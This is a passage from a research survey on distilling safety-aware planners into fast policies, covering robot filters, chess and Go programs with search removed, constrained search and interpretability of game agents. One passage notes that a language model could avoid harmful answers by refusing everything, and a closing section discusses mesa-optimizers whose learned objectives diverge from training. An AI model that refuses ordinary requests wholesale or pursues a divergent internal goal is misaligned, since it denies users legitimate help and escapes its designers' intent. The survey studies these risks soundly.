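| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
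| Soft actor-critic and filter labels | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and filter labels | 0% | 7.0% |
| Filter labels only | 0% | 2.0% |

Every policy trained on the filter's labels avoided collisions in the three-robot test, including the one based on soft actor-critic, the method most exposed to action aliasing. The last row shows pure distillation, with no reinforcement learning, which led to the fewest collisions in the crowd. Its robots reached only 92.6% of their goals there, against 99.6% for the full method, because a student that only copies can't improve on its teacher's route. Yet the same basic technique produced the twelve-term student, which went through the obstacle in 60.8% of scenarios. The tasks and networks differ, but so do the labels, which here include many states close to a collision.

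DAgger did the same job for the pneumatic arm, and the choice of which goals got new labels also mattered. Late in training, Samuel and Verma limited three rounds to the half of the goals where the student was weakest, and its success rate rose by 2.4, 2.6 and 1.4 points. A round spread evenly over all goals lowered it by 3 points, and a round confined to the nearest goals lowered the overall rate by 9. Sheng, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) automate a similar choice in *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC*, where they copy a planner for a power converter. They keep only the states where the student and the planner choose different actions.

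Wu and colleagues' results mostly fit this pattern. On the water-pouring task, distilling the safety teacher on fixed recordings gave 24% to 31% safe runs, depending on the recordings, while distilling it on fresh runs by the student gave 64%. But the second method also raised the costs gradually, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh data. In block stacking, a policy that imitated recordings of the teacher was safer, at 59% against 48%.

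Putting the constraint into the training objective also helps, as the twelve-term formula and the safety reward both show, but a reward is hard to balance. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained the CBF-RL method for three robots and four obstacles, robots collided in 4.7% to 67.3% of episodes, depending on the sensors and the type of control, and at most about 12% reached their goals. The researchers blame the penalty for approaching obstacles, since every route through a crowd approaches one. They tried only three weights for the safety reward, with one training run each, so better tuning might close part of the gap.

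It is harder to recognize a safe student before deployment. Across 21 policies, Gadipudi and colleagues found that a lower distillation loss went with fewer collisions (rank correlation 0.86). Their loss gives heavy weight to states near a collision, and it varied about a hundredfold between policies. Average error hardly predicted anything for Samuel and Verma's pneumatic arm, but they were comparing students whose errors were almost equal. Engineers can therefore treat a large error near obstacles as a clear warning, but they can learn little from a small difference in average error.

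Even a test that runs the policy can mislead if it is too easy. Gadipudi and colleagues trained four versions of a policy with different weights on the filter's labels. None collided in 300 episodes with three robots. With 16 robots, the collision rates ranged from 1.3% for the highest weight to 36% for the lowest. The version with the lowest weight had reached the most goals in the three-robot test, so an engineer with only those results would have picked the version that collided most often with 16 robots.

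## Agents run with search or written reasoning switched off

In most distillation experiments, the student and teacher are separate systems that differ in several ways. AlphaZero and similar programs allow a cleaner comparison because a single network both guides the search and learns to imitate its results. Researchers can switch off the search, let the same network choose the moves, and measure how much worse the program plays.

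### Board games without search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made this comparison with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After 40 days of training, the full program and its raw network played in the same tournament. The full program searched for five seconds per move, while the raw network played whichever move it rated most probable. The full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 and the raw network 3,055. By the usual formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 200,000.

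Imitation still made the raw network a strong player. Its rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. Longer training would not necessarily close the gap between the raw network and the full program, because a better network also improves the search.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared the chess programs AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same idea, with and without search. It also introduced a new network designed to play without search. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, provided the training data by estimating the chance of winning after every legal move in about 530 million positions. The largest version of the network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict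 these estimates. When it plays, it scores each legal move and chooses the one with the highest score, without looking at the opponent's replies.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles failed without search | Puzzles failed with search | Time per move without search | Time per move with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 43.9% | 4.4% | 4.5 ms | 293 ms |
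| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 11.4% | 0.4% | 4.3 ms | 116 ms |
| Transformer and its teacher, Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 57 ms | 1,525 ms |

In each pair, the version with search has an expected score of 91% to 98% against the version without it. The gap is wider on the puzzles, which are 10,000 positions where the program has to find every move of a known solution. Without search, the networks failed these 10 to 28 times as often. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

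Searching one move ahead recovered almost a third of the rating AlphaZero lost when its search was switched off. Its rating was 1,777 when it played its most probable move, and 1,992 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the move that led to the best one.

### Strong on average, with occasional blunders

The transformer earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. The strong players who reviewed its games found that it usually lost to programs because of a single tactical blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop after a simple pawn advance.

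Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish such mistakes more severely than people do, but they also offer two other explanations for the difference in ratings. People often resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them. People and programs also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

A strong player can have this weakness because rare blunders add up over a game. Suppose a program makes a losing blunder on 1% of its moves. It has a 67% chance of getting through a 40-move game without one. If a search catches nine out of ten blunders, the share of good moves rises only from 99% to 99.9%, but the share of games without a blunder rises to 96%. An average over moves, such as the training loss, barely changes. The rating may not change much either if the opponents are too weak to exploit the blunders.

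A robot has no opponent trying to exploit its mistakes, but it makes many more decisions than a chess player. At ten decisions a second, a robot that makes one serious error per million decisions would make one about every 28 hours.

Search catches blunders in two ways. It plays out the opponent's reply, so a lost bishop shows up in the predicted position even if the network overlooked it. It also combines many evaluations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero averages the network's estimates over all the positions it explores, so errors tend to cancel out. But if the network misjudges a whole family of similar positions in the same direction, the average is wrong too.

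The student also plays worse in unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, a small version of the transformer fell from 2,054 to 1,539 points. The pieces move by almost the same rules, but the opening positions differ from those in the training data.

Part of the loss comes from what the student copies. Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network to predict Stockfish's scores for the moves and another to copy only Stockfish's best move. With equal amounts of data, the first network's rating was 252 points higher. Data that records only the best move doesn't show how good the others are, so a move that is almost as good and a move that loses the queen count as equally wrong in training. LeCun's compiling step has the same limitation because it copies only the planner's chosen actions. A planner also scores every alternative it considers,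 and engineers could train the student on those scores, as they did with the ACAS Xu table.

### Opponents that look for the blunders

Tournament ratings measure play against opponents that were not trained to beat a specific program. An opponent trained to beat one program can steer the game toward positions that program misjudges. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the best-known study of such opponents, targeted KataGo, a leading open-source Go program in the style of AlphaZero.

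More search made KataGo harder to trick. In the study, KataGo searched again for longer from 10 positions where it still had a chance to win. It found a winning move in 8 of them with 500,000 visits (steps through the tree of possible continuations), and many positions needed far fewer. For comparison, AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move during training.

The traps also became deeper when KataGo searched more. In six games with little search, KataGo lost its stones only three moves after the decisive mistake, but with more search the delay was never shorter than five moves. The adversary could still win with these deeper traps, and it won games even when KataGo used a million visits per move.

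*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses against this weakness, including a different type of neural network. All three defended programs remained vulnerable to cyclic attacks, which exploit groups of stones that form a ring. Go should be a favorable case for such defenses, because the programs on average play far better than any person and the game rewards resisting an opponent.

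Search corrects many of the network's errors, but it relies on the same network to evaluate positions, so a consistent misjudgment can survive even a very long search. A planner can fail in the same way if its learned critic or world model is consistently wrong about some situations. A policy distilled from that planner would then copy its mistakes and add errors of its own.

### A rule the network never had to learn

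Neither AlphaZero nor its raw network ever plays an illegal move because, as Silver and colleagues describe, the program masks out illegal moves after the network has produced its output. This step doesn't need the search, so the raw network's legal play isn't evidence that hard constraints survive distillation.

Ruoss and colleagues found that, without the mask, the network that copied Stockfish's best moves chose a legal move in all of 1,000 opening positions, 99.6% of puzzle positions and 99.5% of positions from ordinary games. This is impressive, since the network chooses from 1,968 moves and only about 30 are legal in a typical position. But if errors are independent, a 99.5% rate per move means that about 18% of 40-move games would contain an illegal move.

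The network that predicted scores was much worse. Without the mask, its top choice was legal in 0.5% of ordinary positions and in none of the opening positions. Ruoss and colleagues had trained it only on legal moves, because Stockfish can score only those, so nothing in its training lowered the scores of illegal moves. A robot policy trained behind a safety filter has the same problem if its training never penalizes the proposals the filter corrects.

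The transformer needed other run-time checks. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position and can't count repetitions. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule that detects the third repetition and treats it as a draw. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network gave several moves nearly the same top score and sometimes switched between different ways of winning without finishing the game. When all of the top five moves scored above 99%, the "searchless" player checked them with Stockfish, the network's teacher, and could play the engine's choice.

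Masking works for legal moves because a program can determine exactly which moves are legal from the rules and the game so far. Some guardrails are similar, such as a limit on a motor's speed. Others depend on what happens later. Steering toward a pedestrian may be harmless if there is time to turn away, so a list of forbidden steering angles can't replace a prediction. AlphaZero's chess rules can't be used to test guardrails that require prediction.

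### Search with a limit on failure

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) adds such a predictive guardrail to AlphaZero-style search. It is designed for problems in which the machine can't observe the true state and has to keep a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. The designer sets a maximum failure rate, such as 1% of runs.

Besides AlphaZero's two outputs, ConstrainedZero's network estimates the probability that the run will later fail. It learns this from completed runs, in which every step before a failure gets the label "failure".

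During the search, the program combines the immediate risk $p$ of an action with the network's estimate $p'$ of the risk afterwards:

$$F = p+\delta(1-p)\,p'$$

The discount $\delta$ controls how much the later risk counts. With $\delta=1$, an immediate risk of 0.5% and a later risk of 1% give a total of about 1.5%, which is above a 1% target. The search averages $F$ over the continuations it explores, then picks the most promising action among those with $F$ below a threshold.

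The program raises the threshold slightly if the estimated risk of an action exceeds it, and otherwise lowers it slightly. It also keeps the threshold at or above the risk of the safest action it has found, so that at least one action is always available. In a bad situation, the program therefore accepts a risk above the target, so the target is not a hard constraint. But the adjustment was essential in the tests. With a fixed threshold during training and use, the program failed in 66% of runs on one task and 69% on another.

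The policy network learns to imitate the actions that this constrained search prefers. Moss and colleagues then ran it without the search on three simulated tasks and measured how often it failed, which many similar studies do not do. In the first task, an agent must stop close to a target on a line, but it can measure its position well only near a distant light. In the second, an aircraft climbs or descends to avoid another one. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground, and any leak counts as a failure.

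| Task | Target failure rate | Full system | Policy network alone | Value network, looking one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a position | 1% | 1% | 1% | 72% |
| Avoiding an aircraft | 1% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Storing carbon dioxide | 5% | 5% | 6% | 38% |

The policy network was about as safe as the full system, and its task performance was only slightly worse. This is the best result for distillation among the agents whose search includes a safety term. But each figure comes from only 100 runs, so the difference between 5% and 6% is a single run. With no failures in 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%, three times the target.

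The policy network avoided failures because it had copied actions from a search that ruled out the riskier ones. The last column makes this clearer by showing an agent that simply maximizes the value network's estimate. Moss and colleagues trained the value network on task rewards with no penalty for failure, so this agent ignores the danger. In the first task, it earned more than twice as much reward as the full system but failed in 72% of runs.

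Running the search without the networks was much worse than running the networks without the search. Search alone, with no learned estimates and randomly suggested actions, led to a near mid-air collision in 32% of aircraft runs and a leak in every carbon dioxide run. Search was necessary to train the policy network, but after training, the network accounted for most of the system's safety in these tests.

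The setup probably helped the copied policy do well. The agents chose from a few discrete actions, such as climbing, descending or holding a constant altitude, so the policy could often match the search's choice exactly. Copying a continuous value such as a steering angle almost always leaves a small error. Moss and colleagues also tested the agents under the conditions they had trained for, and didn't look for worst cases the way the Go adversaries did. Even with search switched off, a separate filter still used the known dynamics to update the agent's belief at every step, and the policy network received a summary of that belief as input.

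### Planning at run time or only during training

A designer can also use the world model to train a fast policy directly, instead of having it copy a planner. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds both planning agents and fast-policy agents around one type of learned world model. It cites LeCun's architecture as a source of the idea that a world model should include costs for the agent's discomfort. The agents are simulated robots in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of tests that records a cost for each violation. They have to reach goals, push boxes or press buttons without touching hazards, usually working from camera images.

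The run-time planner samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps each and predicts each one's reward and safety cost. If enough sequences stay below the cost limit, it keeps the safe ones with the highest reward. Otherwise it keeps those with the lowest cost. It then samples again around the sequences it kept. Each decision takes six rounds, or about 45,000 predicted steps.

The fast policy acts without searching. Training uses imagined 15-step runs inside the world model to adjust the policy toward higher predicted reward and lower predicted cost. The weight on the cost rises when the policy exceeds its cost limit. Huang and colleagues developed this version because planning was too slow for some uses.

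Across five camera-based tasks, the fast policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower safety costs. In a car-racing game, its wheels skidded for an average of 0.04 time steps per run, against 580 for DreamerV3, a similar agent trained only for reward. In a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all ten test runs, but with an average safety cost of 2.2 per run from collisions or leaving the road.

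The planner earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, probably because it could predict their movements as they happened. The fast policy did better at pushing a box, where it found an efficient technique that the planner rarely discovered in its limited number of samples. Huang and colleagues' training curves show the costs of all the variants approaching zero, but they don't establish which variant is safer.

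The experiment also doesn't test LeCun's compiling step, because the fast policy never copied the planner. When the robots used simple numerical inputs, a third network supplied about 5% of the planner's candidate sequences. This network learned only to seek reward, and the planner had to reject its unsafe suggestions. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the network would cause violations if it acted alone, but DreamerV3's results suggest it would do so often.

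Moving the planning into training doesn't remove the need for an accurate world model. When Huang and colleagues trained the world model without requiring it to reconstruct what the robot sees, the fast policy's costs stopped falling. With camera images, they also set the limit on total cost at 2 per run instead of 0, because the model often predicted a small cost even in safe states, and the planner would otherwise have rejected nearly everything.

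A successor, SPOWL (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*), combines both kinds of agent and chooses between them at each step. Its planner looks only three steps ahead, and its fast policy is trained with a cost constraint. Using learned estimates of reward and safety, the robot takes the planner's action only if it is at least as good as the policy's action on both, and otherwise takes the policy's action. The planner supplied over 60% of the actions.

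In this system the fast policy is the cautious fallback, whereas the usual worry is that switching off the planner makes an agent less safe. The fast policy has this role because the planner looks only a short way ahead and relies on a learned model. A planner that checks only three steps ahead and allows one violation in that window could accumulate about 70 violations in a 200-step run while staying within its limit at every check. A policy trained on long-run costs can account for more distant dangers.

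Latyshev and colleagues also ran the planner and the policy separately. Planning helped when the robot had to push objects, because the planner could predict that a badly placed box would create a hazard later. The policy learned faster when the robot had many joints. In a simple navigation task, the planner caused more violations during training, since the data contained few unsafe events to learn the cost model from. The combined system matched or beat both in most tasks, although the paper gives these differences only as plots.

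SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer in all seven tasks on which Latyshev and colleagues compared them, but SafeDreamer had the lower cost in five. In a navigation task with a simulated car, for instance, SPOWL had a cost of 1.0 and a reward of 31.3, while SafeDreamer had no violations but a reward of only 6.6. SafeDreamer's cost was also zero with a four-legged robot, but it had learned almost nothing about the task, and a robot can have few violations simply because it hardly moves.

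A planner's failure to find a safe plan can warn of a coming violation, and an agent that stops planning loses this warning too. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), several planners search in a learned world model for a plan that satisfies a barrier condition, and sometimes they have to act without finding one. With most of the planners, a violation followed within ten steps about 1 time in 30 when the plan had not met the condition, compared with about 1 in 2,000 when it had. Few violations occurred without a failed search beforehand.

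So a planner with an imperfect model can still detect most of the moments when it is in trouble, and an operator could use those warnings to slow or stop the machine. A fast policy outputs an action in those moments just as it does at any other time. Its failure rate alone therefore understates the difference between the two systems, even if the policy copies the planner well.

### Language models trained to reason about safety rules

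Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Loosely, this corresponds to LeCun's slow Mode-2, and answering immediately corresponds to Mode-1. Developers have found two ways to distill parts of this process, and each removes something different.

In deliberative alignment, a training method from OpenAI, developers first give a model a written safety specification and have it reason about how the rules apply to a user's request. They then train the model to produce the same kind of reasoning and answer without the specification in its prompt. In use, the model still reasons before answering, but it has to recall the rules from its training.

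The teacher here is the model with the specification in its prompt, and the student is the model without it. As with a distilled planner, rules are harder to change after distillation, because a developer who edits the specification has to either create new examples and retrain the student or put the new rule in the prompt. The student can also recall a rule incorrectly and then reason carefully from the wrong version.

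*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in reasoning models to their base models, and uses this attribution to improve safety when the model is in use. If that diagnosis is right, examples of good reasoning don't fully replace what the base model learned earlier. Training for the two-armed robots that learned to avoid knocking things over also began with a policy that already had unsafe habits.

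In the second kind of distillation, researchers let a model reason at length, keep only its final answers, and train it to give those answers immediately. They describe this as distilling System 2 into System 1, Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thought. It is much closer to LeCun's compiling step, because the student skips the steps that led the teacher to its answer.

A student model's high average score on ordinary requests could hide rare, serious errors, just as a chess rating can. A fair test would run the same model on the same requests with its reasoning on and off, and include attacks designed specifically for the version without reasoning. Testers would also have to count needless refusals, since a model could avoid harmful answers by refusing everything.

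The analogy does not hold mathematically, because a guardrail cost is a number that a planner can minimize, while a safety specification is text. A model reasons about the specification by predicting more text with the same network that writes the answer. It has no separate cost module to calculate how far an answer is from breaking a rule, and it does not search for the answer with the lowest guardrail cost. Its written reasoning also may not fully reflect how it arrived at the answer.

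There is therefore no safety margin to compare with the student's error, and no optimal action from which to measure that error. Whether a language model stays safe or becomes less safe with its reasoning off, the result is weak evidence about whether a robot would still avoid obstacles without its planner.

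## What can be read from inside a fast policy

Engineers can measure every number inside a fast policy. In some game-playing networks, researchers have found human concepts, future moves and whole plans among those numbers, but they have not found a guardrail. The familiar complaint that nobody can tell why end-to-end networks act as they do is therefore only partly right for a network that copies a planner.

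### What a planner shows and what it hides

Suppose a car's planner brakes for a cyclist. Its log of plans, predicted states and cost terms might show that driving on had a task cost of 2 and a collision cost of 40, while braking had a task cost of 5 and no collision cost. An engineer can test this explanation by setting the weight of the collision term to zero and rerunning the planner from the same state. If the car still brakes, something other than the collision term was enough to make it brake.

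A fast policy outputs only the braking command. The collision term influenced that command during training, through the planner's actions, but the policy has no separate weight for the term that an engineer can set to zero.

The planner's log is less informative when the world model is learned. In LeCun's design, a predicted state is a long list of learned numbers, none of them labeled "cyclist" or "distance". A collision cost of zero may mean that the road ahead is clear, or that the guardrail term fails to detect the cyclist from those numbers. V-JEPA 2's only cost is the distance between the predicted state's list and the goal's, so an engineer can see how far apart the two states are but not in what respect they differ. To find out, the engineer would have to train another network to translate the numbers into labels or images, and then rely on that translation being accurate.

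So both systems contain learned representations that someone has to interpret. The planner's advantage is that it keeps its plans and costs outside them.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network learns to copy the results of a search, so it is a good test case for how much researchers can recover from a student. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in the network's activations, the numbers its units output for a given position. They took some of the concepts from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 more themselves.

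For each concept they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that tries to reproduce the concept's value. They scored it on new positions by

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the probe is no better than a constant guess. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, the probe scored above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 blocks, once training was well under way. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy increased deeper into the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that training on search results put at least one move of look-ahead into the network itself.

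Threats to pieces were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A safety team that looked for hazards only in the last layer could miss them for the same reason.

McGrath and colleagues did not run a causal test, and they say that their method measures only correlation. A probe shows that the network's activations contain some information, but the network may not use it.

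Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, let AlphaZero's search define the concepts. At a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. If $z_t^+$ stands for the network's activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those of a rejected line, they look for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for every } t$$

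The vector's direction separates the lines the search chose from those it rejected. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, favors a sparse vector. Reversing the inequality finds what the chosen line avoids, such as losing a piece.

In a test of the general approach on known strategic themes, adding a theme's vector to the network's activations before it chose a move led it to solve more puzzles on that theme. The vectors that best fitted held-out data gave the largest gains. This is causal evidence that the network uses these directions, although the paper reports the gains only as curves.

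To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues kept only vectors whose concepts they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that exemplify them. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a novelty check removed 27.1% of the rest. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

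| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

"Correct" means the player chose AlphaZero's move. Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the four players got 13 of 52 puzzles correct in the first set and 24 of 52 in the second. The second set may have been easier, and no comparison group practiced without AlphaZero's solutions. Still, some of what the network had learned was simple enough for people to pick up from a few examples.

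The method needs a search tree to supply pairs of chosen and rejected lines. For a distilled policy, the planner can supply these pairs. A safety team could collect plans that the planner rejected because of a guardrail cost, run the student on the predicted states, and look for a direction in its activations that separates the rejected plans from the accepted ones. None of the studies described here tried this.

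### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a 109-million-parameter version of Leela Chess Zero's network. Leela's developers trained it on search results from an earlier model, so it is a distilled policy in the strict sense. It is also convenient to study because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

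The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves without search but a smaller network doesn't. In a typical puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player's next move wins. If the network looks ahead, it should represent that later move internally before it chooses the first one.

The main test is called activation patching. The researchers changed one detail of a chess position, such as adding a pawn, so that the original correct move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations of a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the network then gave the original correct move a lower probability, the activations they had replaced held information the network needed to choose that move.

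In the tenth layer, patching the square where the later move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one component of the twelfth layer often passes this information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first move. The network has about 1.5 million numbers like the one that controls this transfer. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one number to zero cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5. A probe built on the same idea predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

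The researchers chose these hard puzzles to bring out look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The results also cover only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

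### A correct plan that the network does not follow

An auditor who finds the right plan inside a policy can't assume that the policy will carry it out, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They identified the move that the same Leela network favored after each layer by sending that layer's activations straight to the output stage. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but no longer did at the final layer.

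The look-ahead had worked in these "forgotten" puzzles, but something in the last layers overrode it. Patching and probing gave results similar to the earlier ones, with the later move readable up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, often involving a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

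Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. Using Stockfish's scores, they found that the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations in the opposite direction, so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change alone, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in a set they hadn't used to choose the direction or strength of the shift. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

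They also ran the search that produces the network's training targets. On the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The search would therefore have given the network the right target, but such positions had probably never come up in training. The network had learned to prefer cautious moves, which usually work, and it applied that preference to positions where they don't.

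In chess, this error makes the network too careful, but nothing about the mechanism guarantees that other policies will err toward caution. A driving policy could correctly predict a collision in its middle layers and still drive on, because keeping up with traffic was the right choice in nearly all of its training data. Evidence that a policy predicts a hazard is therefore weak evidence that the policy will avoid the hazard.

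### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a planner to copy or an explicit world model.

Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of a box-pushing puzzle, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions form a map of the agent's plan. The map improved when the researchers made the agent wait a few steps before moving, which suggests that the agent refines its plan as it computes.

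For the causal test, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The table compares how often the agent then solved the level by the long route with how often it did so when the vectors came from untrained probes.

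| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied widely across the five sets tested, but the gap is large in most columns. Editing the plan inside the network usually changes its behavior.

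Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to work out much of the planning method in an agent of the same type. They could read the plan directly from the network's working memory, which consists of 96 channels, each holding one number per square of the board. Of these channels, 59 record paths. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

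The network builds a path from both ends, forward from the box and backward from the target, one or a few squares at a time. When a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase it, so that another path can replace it. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other.

Erasing the stored values of the 59 path channels at each step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%. When the researchers made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards was then able to solve a 40-by-40 level.

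This is probably the closest anyone has come to reading a fast policy the way an engineer reads a planner's log. Still, 21 of the 96 channels had no clear interpretation, even though the game has only four possible moves and a fully visible board.

### Has anyone located a safety constraint?

The wall signals in the Sokoban agent look most like a constraint, since they remove forbidden steps from a plan. But the agent learns about walls from every failed push, because the game never lets a box enter one. A guardrail rules out something physically possible, so a distilled policy learns about it only from the planner's choices. The nearest Sokoban equivalent would be a signal against pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and neither study isolates one.

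Leela's preference for safe play is a better candidate because the network could play otherwise, and because Sandmann and colleagues changed its behavior by steering against that preference. However, they located a direction in the activations but did not identify the mechanism that produces the preference. They also measured safety with Stockfish's formulas, which may not match what the network represents. And the preference is one of several considerations that together determine the move, so, like a guardrail cost with a finite weight, it doesn't forbid any move outright.

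To show that a policy contains a working guardrail, researchers would need to find a signal inside it that predicts violations and show that the policy relies on that signal to avoid them. Amplifying the signal should make the policy keep further from violations, and removing it should cause violations that the planner's guardrail would have prevented, without changing other behavior. All of this is feasible with existing methods.

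A guarantee would also require the signal to work in every relevant state, but these methods measure averages and success rates. The most successful change to the Sokoban agent's plan still failed in about one in 80 levels. Reading a network's internals can reveal a missing or weak guardrail before it causes an accident, but it can't yet replace a proof or a statistical test of the policy's behavior.

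### A student with its own search

If a student learns to plan internally, it must have an objective for its plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that runs its own search for good actions. The objective of that search comes from training, so it may match the designers' objective only in situations like those in the training data.

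The cart on its track shows how this could happen in distillation. Suppose the planner has a proportional penalty with a weight of 100 for crossing the line at 1 metre, and the goal in every training run is at 2 metres or less. A student that searched internally with a weight of 2 would choose the same stopping points, so no amount of this data could be used to distinguish the two weights. When the goal moves to 5 metres, the planner still stops at the line, but the student stops at 4 metres.

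Imitating a known planner leaves less room for such a mismatch than learning from rewards does. A reward at the end of a run is compatible with many internal objectives, while a planner gives the right action for each state and can also score the alternatives. The designers also know the planner's objective, so they can choose training situations that expose a wrong one. For example, a single run with the goal at 5 metres would rule out a weight of 2. After training, auditors can still compare the policy with the planner to look for disagreements.

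Even in a system with an explicit planner, the policy module may learn its own internal search. It has to predict the planner's choices without running the planner, and looking ahead is one way to do that. Leela's network learned to look ahead while copying search results, so imitation doesn't prevent internal search and may well encourage it.

The Sokoban agent provides evidence of a mismatch between an agent's training reward and its internal score for routes. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a correct score should fall as a route gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels don't reflect length at all. The agent usually picks the shorter route only because a short path connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call the agent a mesa-optimizer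 and consider the mismatch benign, which it is in a game where a detour loses a few points.

The forgotten puzzles are the most relevant evidence for a student that copied a search. The student got them wrong even though its training target was almost always right. The researchers attribute this to a habit that overrides the look-ahead. That is a simpler fault than a search with the wrong objective, but it has the same effect on behavior in unfamiliar positions. None of these studies compares the internal objectives of two networks trained on the same task, one by imitation and the other by rewards, so how much imitation helps is still unknown.

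### Students that people can read

Designers can choose a student simple enough to read instead of interpreting a network afterwards. VIPER, a method that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, copies a network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action. It works like DAgger, but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward, according to the teacher's value estimates.

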